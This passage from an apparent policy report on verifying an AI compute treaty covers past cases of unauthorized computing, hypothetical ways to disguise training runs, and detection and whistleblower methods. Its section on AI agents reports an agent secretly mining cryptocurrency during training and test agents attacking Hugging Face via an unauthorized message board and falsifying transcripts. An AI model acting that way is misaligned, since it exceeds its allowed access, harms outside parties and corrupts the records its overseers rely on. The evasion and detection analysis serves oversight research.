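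The backward pass will therefore probably still be detectable after "training" and "inference" stop being useful names for jobs. On chips that do both, a verifier would have to measure how much training took place, which is much harder than finding out whether there was any. An alternative is to limit the speed of a whole cluster regardless of what it runs. *How to Catch a GPU* includes two proposals that set such limits, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP a second, about the peak speed of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Technicians could check such a limit by counting chips, but it would also restrict companies that only wanted to serve more users.

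## Past cases of unauthorized computing and how they were found

No compute treaty is in force, so nobody has caught an operator breaking one by relabeling a training run. The closest evidence comes from cases where people, and more recently AI agents, used large computers for work the owners had not approved. In two of the four cases here, people who legitimately worked with the machines used them to mine cryptocurrency. In the other two, AI agents did things during training or testing that nobody had asked them to do.

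### Mining at the owner's expense

A computer mines a cryptocurrency by performing long calculations for the currency's network in return for coins. This takes a lot of electricity and machine time, so mining is much more attractive if someone else pays for them.

The NSF Office of Inspector General (2014), which investigates misuse of money from the US National Science Foundation, told Congress in March 2014 about a researcher who had mined bitcoins on supercomputers at two universities. He used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The report does not give the number of processors he used or how long he used them. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $150,000 would rent 2,500 chip-days on H100s, enough for about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. This is less than a tenth of the draft agreement's general limit on training runs.

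According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), one of the two centers noticed odd behavior in the user's account on a weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. Staff cut the connection and investigated whether an intruder had taken over the account. The user then explained that he had started the programs himself.

He said he was testing the computers, but neither university had authorized any tests. He lost his access to all NSF-funded supercomputers. Investigators knew who had done the computing, what it cost and what it produced, but the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) says they lacked the evidence to establish criminal intent. The investigators recommended barring him from federal awards for three years and recovering the costs.

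In the other mining case, security officers arrested several scientists at the Russian nuclear weapons center in Sarov in 2018. Early reports said they had tried to use the center's supercomputer. The BBC's *Russian nuclear scientists arrested for 'Bitcoin mining plot'* gives its capacity as 1 petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second. A single H100 has about the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, although supercomputers are normally rated on more precise, slower arithmetic.

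The court described a smaller operation. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) cites the court's press service as saying that three colleagues used idle work computers on the institute's local network. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) adds, from court materials, that they worked mostly at night between May and September 2017 and caused $17,700 in damage. Even if they had run the whole supercomputer at full speed for those five months, it would have performed only about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, barely above the level at which the draft agreement would require approval for a training run.

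It is less clear how the center found out. The supercomputer was supposed to stay off the internet. The BBC, citing the Russian news service Mash, reports that the security department received an alert when the scientists tried to connect it. Such an early alert is hard to reconcile with five months of mining. The group may have used ordinary computers for months before trying the supercomputer, or the early report may have been wrong about the alert as well as the machine.

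### AI agents that exceeded their tasks

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba built ROME, an AI agent that writes software and uses tools to complete tasks. During training, ROME diverted some of the available chip capacity to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The developers learned of this from cloud firewall alerts and found the cause by matching the alerts with the training logs.

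A usage record would probably not have raised suspicion, because the mining ran inside a training job that the company itself had started. The scheduler would have shown the expected job on the expected chips.

The same is true of a much larger incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents taking the company's cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. Their counts don't directly measure computing capacity, since one chip can run many agents.

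OpenAI published its own technical report in August 2026. Its timeline shows several occasions on which staff saw part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
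| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service that agents had overloaded. Staff found signs of a takeover and shut the service down |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI |
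| July 20 | OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, contacted the company and realized that the two incidents were connected |

OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert to make the connection with Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though an internal team had seen agents using one in May.

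OpenAI is the only source for the dates, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it handled the incident. The company has an interest in making the timeline look good, but several entries reflect badly on it, which makes them believable.

The cleanup also shows how easily a small job can escape notice. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models most responsible. On July 29, they found another version of the model still running, with little traffic. They had missed it despite having full access to the company's systems and every reason to search thoroughly.

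### What gave each case away

The table compares the events that started each inquiry with the evidence that identified the cause.

| Case | What started the inquiry | What identified the cause |
|---|---|---|
| University supercomputers | Odd account behavior and a foreign connection | The user's own explanation |
| Sarov | An attempt to connect to the internet, according to press reports | Not clear from press reports |
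| Alibaba | Firewall alerts | Training logs |
| OpenAI | Network and outage alerts, then an alert about account activity | Stored credentials, confirmed by Hugging Face |

Network traffic played a part in all four cases, and none of the published accounts describes someone first noticing too many busy chips. Later, records of computer use presumably allowed the universities to calculate the cost of the researcher's mining, and Alibaba's developers needed their logs to identify the agent. This suggests that job records are more useful for establishing the size and source of a known problem than for raising the first suspicion, at least when nobody routinely checks them against a declaration.

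Cryptocurrency mining may be unusually easy to detect from network traffic. A miner has to exchange data with the currency's network to get paid, and at a secure site that connection alone can trigger an alert. A training run doesn't need such a connection, and firewalls and other security tools would be unlikely to flag the traffic between its chips. An undeclared run could therefore avoid the kind of alert that exposed most of these cases.

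Hugging Face helped OpenAI understand the incident because OpenAI's agents had harmed Hugging Face, which investigated and went public. It could tell OpenAI that its inquiry had turned up the same credentials and an OpenAI server name. Training a model in secret doesn't damage anyone else's computers, so no victim would complain. The nearest equivalents to Hugging Face are a cloud company that bills for the machines and an electricity company that meters the site, but neither has a loss to explain.

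Records are also more reliable when a suspect cannot alter them. The researcher did not run the universities' monitoring systems, and OpenAI could not edit Hugging Face's logs. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive.

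### A rogue user and a rogue employer

All these people and agents acted against the wishes of the organization that owned the computers. In a treaty breach, that organization would itself order the undeclared training run.

The researcher's excuse failed because the universities knew what they had authorized. But if a manager has ordered an undeclared training run, an engineer who asks about it can get a truthful answer that the job is authorized, along with a project name and a cost code. The company's rules permit the job, and the engineer may not know that the treaty forbids it.

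Of these events, the June 27 alert at OpenAI most resembles that situation. Staff responded and found a legitimate test that seemed to explain what they were seeing. They advised letting the test continue, although agents had already taken control of an internal service. No one had deceived them, but a manager who wanted to hide a training run could supply an equally plausible explanation and would also have the authority to end the inquiry.

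Reports of an undeclared training run would also have to go to different people than reports of mining. At Sarov, the security department reportedly handed the suspects to the Federal Security Service, and a court sent one of them to a penal colony for more than three years. If the state had ordered the computing, the same department would be protecting it, and the employee who reported it would be the one at risk of prison. An employee who reports a colleague for mining usually has the employer's support, but one who reports the employer has to find an outside body that will listen and, in some countries, a way to leave the country.

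An employer hiding a training run faces some difficulties that a rogue user avoids. The three men at Sarov could use whatever computers were idle at night. A large training run depends on administrators and technicians, even if managers divide the work so that each person sees only part of it. Managers can give these people false accounts of the work, but employees who later compare what they were told may find that the accounts conflict.

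These cases provide almost no evidence about whether employees would report misuse that their organization wants to continue, because they test only whether an organization can catch misuse that it wants to stop. In the published accounts, monitoring tools or security staff started the inquiries, and no colleague of the miners or the developers came forward to an outside authority.

An agreement could use some of the same methods if someone besides the operator received the alerts. For example, if a firewall alert also went to an inspector, a manager alone could not dismiss it. But the inspector would still need an alert that training sets off, such as one based on the regular exchanges between chips, and would have to check the explanation for the alert against the operator's declaration.

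### Cases that nobody found

The number of known cases does not give the detection rate. If *D* cases came to light and each case had a probability *p* of detection, the expected total is:

total cases ≈ D ÷ p

Four detected cases could mean five cases in total if 80% are detected, or 400 if 1% are. The detected cases don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

The publicly known cases are also a poor sample of those that organizations detected. An inspector general reports regularly to Congress, and the Russian case went through a court. Alibaba's developers chose to describe their agent's behavior in a research paper, and Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew of the connection. But a company that catches an employee mining cryptocurrency at night can fire them without telling anyone. Incidents are therefore more likely to become public if they involve public money, a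 prosecution, an outside victim or unusual technology.

The delays in these cases are biased in the same way, because they include only misuse that somebody eventually found. Still, they were long enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which about 190 H100s could finish in the five months of mining at Sarov, and about 1,300 could finish in the 23 days OpenAI took to get from its June alert to the connection with Hugging Face.

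Late discovery is also more serious for training than for mining. An employer that stops a miner after five months has lost some electricity and machine time, and may recover the coins. Inspectors who discover a training run after five months may find the model finished and its weights already copied elsewhere.

Researchers could measure a detection rate directly if an operator agreed to help. Senior managers would approve a series of harmless but undeclared training jobs and tell only a few people. Because the researchers would know about every job, they could count how many the staff noticed and missed, and measure how long each detection took. To test how staff would respond to a rogue employer, managers would also have to answer their questions with a false but plausible explanation, and the researchers would record who accepted it. Staff would still not face the threats that might accompany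 a real breach, so the result would probably overstate their willingness to report one.

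## Which breaches staff could see, case by case

Nobody has published such an experiment, so working through particular breaches is the best guide for now to what staff would notice. The six cases here are set at invented sites and use the limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Unless otherwise stated, the chips are H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, and there are 2.3 to 6.5 interruptions per thousand server-days, the range in Meta's published figures.

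Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who would know about each type of violation. For undeclared work on a known cluster, the only infrastructure staff they list are those who oversee or manage the cluster. For an undeclared cluster, they add people who build, maintain and guard data centers, supply chips and power, or handle procurement and accounts. The list for known clusters seems too short for the largest runs, which technicians and power engineers would almost certainly notice, but it fits smaller runs well.

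### A run of 10^26 FLOP recorded as serving

Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s and its operator says they are all used to answer users' questions, but 29,000 of them are used to train a model for 100 days. The run passes the draft agreement's general limit of 10^24 FLOP after about one day, so even a very rough estimate of its size would show a breach.

Almost every group would see signs of the run. It would break down 8 to 23 times a day, and each time about 3,600 servers would normally stop together. Power engineers could see the site's load fall by as much as a fifth. Network engineers would see thousands of chips exchanging data at the same regular intervals. The capacity team would see nearly a third of the site assigned to a service whose load never fell at night.

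The operator could say that one large customer had ordered bulk inference. That would explain the steady load but not the lack of output text. At the speed the SGLang Team measured, 29,000 chips would generate about 7 trillion tokens a day, or 28 terabytes at four bytes a token. A larger model would generate less, but if the operator's explanation were true, a storage or network engineer should still find a great deal of text being saved or leaving the site.

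A reliability engineer who could open the job would know within minutes that it was a training run. She would still have to rule out an exemption, because the draft lets the authorities allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An inspector could quickly check whether the run was exempt.

Staff without access to the job would need to compare records. A power engineer knows when the load fell, and a hardware technician knows which chip failed at that moment. Over a week, their records would show single failures in one hall repeatedly stopping machines in several others, which wouldn't happen if the machines were serving separate copies of a model.

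### A run of 10^24 FLOP inside a research allocation

A laboratory with 20,000 H100s might reserve 2,000 of them for research and declare that the researchers run only small experiments. One team could then use 296 of these chips (37 servers) for 100 days, enough for just over 10^24 FLOP.

Researchers are supposed to train models, so evidence of training would not indicate a breach in this case. Power engineers would see an extra 0.3 megawatts in halls whose load changes all the time. Technicians would replace a few parts. Software would probably handle nearly all of the 8 to 23 interruptions, and an engineer called to one of the others would find an ordinary training job.

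Only the total is unusual, and the scheduler administrators are best placed to calculate it. One administrator could find that the same account had used about 30,000 chip-days on the same servers, in closely spaced jobs.

The innocent explanation is that the team ran a hundred separate experiments. Each could use up to 10^22 FLOP without approval, and together they would use as much chip time as the forbidden run. To tell the difference, someone has to know whether each job started from the previous job's saved weights. A storage administrator might see that from the files, and a researcher on the project would know. Even a hundred separate experiments might be a breach, because the draft's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches for the best training settings.

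Very few people need to know about a run this small. For the same reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that methods based on personnel would be reliable for small-scale deployment.

### A declared run that continues past its declared total

Suppose an operator declares a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 512 H100s, and inspectors approve it. At 40% utilization, the run should take 29 days, but it continues for 57.

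Everyone who works on those servers knows that the job is training, and the declaration says so too. A scheduler administrator can establish that it used 512 chips for 57 days, or about 29,200 chip-days. But the same chip-days are consistent with very different totals:

| How the chips ran | Total after 57 days |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic at 20% utilization | 5 × 10^23 FLOP, as declared |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization | 10^24 FLOP, twice the declared total |
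| 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the declared total |

The administrator may not know which row applies, because researchers choose the number format in the training code and the scheduler doesn't record it. A dashboard's utilization figure doesn't help, because it can read 100% in all three rows. Baker and colleagues report that true utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software, although large training runs commonly reach about half of the theoretical maximum.

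An operator could also make an honest mistake about which operations to count. To save memory, training software often discards results from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform a third more operations than the formula based on parameters and tokens gives. The draft counts "mathematical operations done", which seems to include the repeated ones.

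A slow run is therefore a plausible excuse, and the administrator may not know the declared total. But someone who can read the training log can normally see how many tokens the run has processed. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches 5 × 10^23 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens, whatever the number format or utilization. A reliability engineer with access to the log and a compliance officer with the declaration could work out in one conversation whether the run had exceeded its declared total.

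A verifier could make the administrator's figures more useful by converting the declared total into chip time. Baker and colleagues describe a version that assumes the operator used its chips efficiently:

accepted chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

At an assumed utilization of 50%, the declaration would justify about 11,700 chip-days, which this job used up on day 23. An honest operator running at 40% would also exceed that allowance, so the verifier would have to choose a realistic figure or help the operator become more efficient. A declaration that stated the number of chips and an end date would be simpler, and anyone on site could check it against a calendar.

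### A reinforcement-learning run made mostly of generation

This example uses a model that existed before the agreement, so the draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training applies. Lawyers could argue over whether Scher and colleagues' definitions extend that limit to newer models.

The operator accurately declares 88 chips in one hall as a training run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP and 352 chips in another as inference. But for 30 days, the 352 chips generate attempts for the 88 chips to learn from. If the training software uses every generated token once, generation adds 3 × 10^22 FLOP and brings the whole run to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the limit.

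Nobody in either hall sees a false label. Technicians and power engineers in the generating hall see inference because the chips are doing inference. Network engineers can see the most, because new weights keep arriving from the training hall. A single engineer with flow records could tell which servers sent the weights, how much they sent and how often. The operator could explain a few transfers as evaluations of a model still in training, but evaluating the model after every batch would take far more chips than most developers would use for evaluation.

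The network records contain server names, and the scheduler's records contain job names and owners. Showing that the "inference" job was supplying the training job takes both, and someone then has to compare them with the declaration. Inspectors could also find the connection in the training code, all of which an operator must submit for a run of this size, because reinforcement learning code has to include a way to get the attempts it trains on.

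### One run divided among jobs or sites

The easiest way to divide a run is by time. On 256 chips, a job reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 27 hours. An operator could stop each job just before that point and start the next from the saved weights, so no single job needed approval. After about 114 days, the series would pass 10^24 FLOP. Administrators would see a job of the same size start almost every day, and one of them could add up the jobs' compute in an afternoon. Time limits and restarts are common enough to explain the pattern, but the total would be the same whatever the reason for the restarts.

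Splitting a run across sites makes it harder to detect. Suppose four sites each declare a separate, approved run on 400 chips for 60 days. Each run uses about 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the general limit, but if the four are really one run, the total is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Site staff would see a training run of the declared size and have no reason to complain. The sites would still have to exchange updates, though low-communication training can keep the traffic small. In one test in *SPICE* (2026), eight copies of a model trained at nearly the same speed when the researchers cut each copy's connection from 10 gigabits a second to 1. The test did not include the delays of a long-distance link. A network engineer at one site could mistake the transfers for backups or copies of training data.

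That engineer could establish that the site regularly exchanged data with three others. To show that the data belonged to a single run, they would need an engineer at another site, whose records should contain the same transfers at the same times, or a central capacity team that knew all four projects. The connection speed wouldn't affect whether this was a breach, because the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together.

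MIRI considers a more extreme version, in which an evader spreads the training over tens of thousands of secret sites, each too small to need registration. Technicians would have to visit every site, and MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee their silence. MIRI is probably right that many people would be involved, but each technician might see only a few chips that are legal to own. The people who planned the visits or bought the equipment would be much better witnesses. Inspecting one site might also reveal network evidence of the others, although the operator could route its traffic to make this difficult.

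### An undeclared cluster with its own crew

An operator could put 2,000 H100s in a locked hall at a known data center, leave the hall out of its declarations, and have a small, trusted crew look after the machines. The H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

The scheduler and network engineers for the rest of the site may see nothing, because the hall has its own systems. Power and cooling engineers still have to supply it with about 2 megawatts and remove the heat. Builders, guards, delivery drivers and purchasing staff may also know about it. They could all be told that the hall belongs to another tenant or to the military. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, so a claim that inspectors had made special arrangements for the hall would be believable.

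This is the only one of the six cases in which a breach can be established without finding out what the chips are doing. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, so three eight-chip servers in an undeclared hall are a breach. The operator must also give the authorities a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the location, type and number of chips and, where available, their serial numbers. If a technician noted the serial numbers of a few servers, an inspector could check them against the register.

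Power engineers could compare the site's total load with the load of the declared halls, though they can't read serial numbers from outside. An unexplained 2 megawatts would be easy to find at a 10-megawatt site and much harder at a 100-megawatt one, where the cooling load varies by that much with the weather. The engineers would also need someone to tell them which halls the operator had declared.

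Stealing chips from the declared halls by reporting them broken would be risky. The draft counts broken chips as working until the authorities certify their destruction, so the operator would still have to account for them. Technicians would also know that the chips had never failed.

### The six cases compared

| Breach | Who has the best view | Innocent explanation | What one person could establish | What needs two groups |
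|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP recorded as serving | Reliability engineers; most others see signs | Bulk inference for one customer | That the job is training, with access to it | Linking failures in one hall to power drops in others |
| 10^24 FLOP in a research allocation | Scheduler administrators | Many small experiments | Total chip-days of one account | Whether each job continued from the last one's weights |
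| Run past its declared total | Reliability engineers with the training log | Low utilization or lost time | Chips and days, or tokens processed | Comparing the total with the declaration |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly generation | Network engineers | Evaluation of a model in training | Repeated deliveries of weights | Matching servers to job names and the declaration |
| Run divided among jobs | Scheduler administrators | Time limits and restarts | The chain and its total chip-days | Usually only the declared limit |
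| Run divided among sites | Central capacity team | Separate runs, with backups between sites | Regular transfers to other sites | Matching the transfers and projects at each site |
| Undeclared cluster | Power, cooling, building and supply staff | Another tenant or a military customer | That the chips exist, with access to the hall | Comparing the site's load with the declared halls |

These are judgments about what staff could find if they looked. They depend partly on company papers and unreviewed preprints, and no one has tested them with real staff.

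### How far one warning sign goes

Most of the evidence that staff or monitoring software could collect also has an innocent explanation, and honest jobs greatly outnumber disguised ones. Suppose an inspector runs detection software on jobs declared as inference, and one in 1,000 of them is really training. The software catches 98.9% of the training jobs and wrongly flags 3.06% of the others. These rates are in line with the results of Rahman and Tajdari, who tested at most eight chips at a time.

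Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 are training and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 3,057 of the 99,900 honest jobs. The chance that a flagged job is training is therefore:

99 ÷ (99 + 3,057) = 3.1%

Catching every training job would raise the share of flags that are right to only 3.2%, because nearly all flags come from honest work. Testing fewer honest jobs would help much more. A few large jobs use most of the chip time on many clusters, so the inspector could ignore any job too small to matter. If that left 50 jobs, one of them training, a flag would be right about 40% of the time.

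A second warning sign can also help a great deal. If it were as accurate as the software and its mistakes were unrelated to the software's, it would flag 98 of the 99 training jobs but only about 94 of the 3,057 others. Training jobs would then make up 51% of the jobs with both signs. A third such sign would raise this to 97%.

The improvement depends on how often the second sign is wrong about the same honest jobs:

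| Honest jobs already flagged that the second sign also flags | False alarms left | Chance that a job with both signs is training |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06% (unrelated mistakes) | 94 | 51% |
| 25% | 764 | 11% |
| 50% | 1,529 | 6% |
| 100% | 3,057 | 3% |

Different signs of training from the same cluster are likely to be wrong in some of the same cases. Genuine bulk inference can keep chips steadily busy, send regular traffic between them and make their power use rise and fall in a rhythm. Monitoring software, a network engineer and a power engineer could therefore all flag the same job for one underlying reason. Two colleagues who read the same dashboard also don't provide independent evidence.

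A dishonest operator could also hide several signs at once. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator controls the software that reads the chip's counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* goes further, treating both the chip and its host computer as potentially untrustworthy. If temperature, memory and power readings all passed through one altered program, they would agree with one another even if they were all false.

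A meter on the building's supply is less vulnerable to this, because changing the chips' software wouldn't change the meter. But the method that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated data could still misclassify bulk inference as training. The best second sign would come from equipment the operator doesn't control and depend on something that doesn't happen in bulk inference. For example, a cloud company's record of repeated weight deliveries would meet both conditions better than another reading from the same chip.

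### What makes a report checkable

An inspector can do little with an employee's report that "Hall 3 is training something secret." The same employee may be able to provide details that the inspector can check against other records. The table gives an invented example for the 37 servers in the research case.

| Detail | Example | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Job identifiers | Jobs 48210 to 48297, one account | Copies of the scheduler database, chip-time totals |
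| Time interval | March 3 to June 11 | Invoices, repair tickets, shift schedules |
| Names of machines | 37 servers in Hall 3, with some serial numbers | The chip register, network records |
| Meter series | Load on their supply fell from 0.30 to 0.09 megawatts at 04:17 on March 9 and recovered at 04:29 | A verifier's meter, cooling flow and temperatures |
| What the operator said | Hall 3 runs only small experiments | The declaration |

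Few employees could fill in every row. A power engineer might know only the 12-minute drop and the name of the supply, but those would let an inspector find the servers and then the job. Exact times are especially useful because they appear in records that different people keep for different purposes. An operator could alter one database fairly easily, but changing the repair tickets and cooling data to match would involve more people. The employee should say what she saw, what a colleague told her and what she inferred, so that the inspector doesn't count one observation twice.

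None of this requires copying the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on what a whistleblower may disclose. Whistleblowers could give a general description and information for further investigation, but could not digitally transfer models, data or code outside a system that keeps them confidential. Baker and colleagues also suggest considering rewards only for allegations that can be independently confirmed, to discourage false ones.

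Inspectors could use interviews to combine details from employees who would be afraid to compare notes themselves. An inspector could ask a power engineer when Hall 3 lost load and, separately, ask an administrator which job restarted then. Neither employee would have to accuse the employer or know what the other had said. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees the declarations relevant to their work on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both the employer's and the verifier's representatives. The operator would regularly send staff to a building that the verifier controls, and all visits would last the same time so that a long one wouldn't identify a whistleblower.

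The draft agreement's whistleblower protections would cover infrastructure staff, but the interviews it describes are for researchers who work in or near restricted fields. The researcher's home state may oversee the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct. If that state had ordered the breach, few people would speak freely.

A report can be useful without proving a breach. Baker and colleagues describe responses to ambiguous evidence that start with a request for clarification and move on to closer checks of particular machines or employees. The draft gives a country five days to clarify. That is long enough to stop a job and prepare an explanation, so an inspector would be wise to secure copies of the relevant records before asking.

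The draft requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection but doesn't define the term. A country has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year, so a vague report would have to compete with better ones. Politics may matter more than evidence. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), a study of verification in 33 arms control treaties, argues that states tend not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. It recommends continuous monitoring in which computing anomalies automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to make an accusation.

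An automatic trigger that relied on one warning sign would raise too many false alarms. At the rates above, it would produce 3,156 flags for those 20 visits. The trigger would need to combine signs from separate sources, which could include a detailed employee report. If the verifier already held copies of the job records and its own meter readings, it could check the 12 minutes on March 9 before asking for permission to enter.
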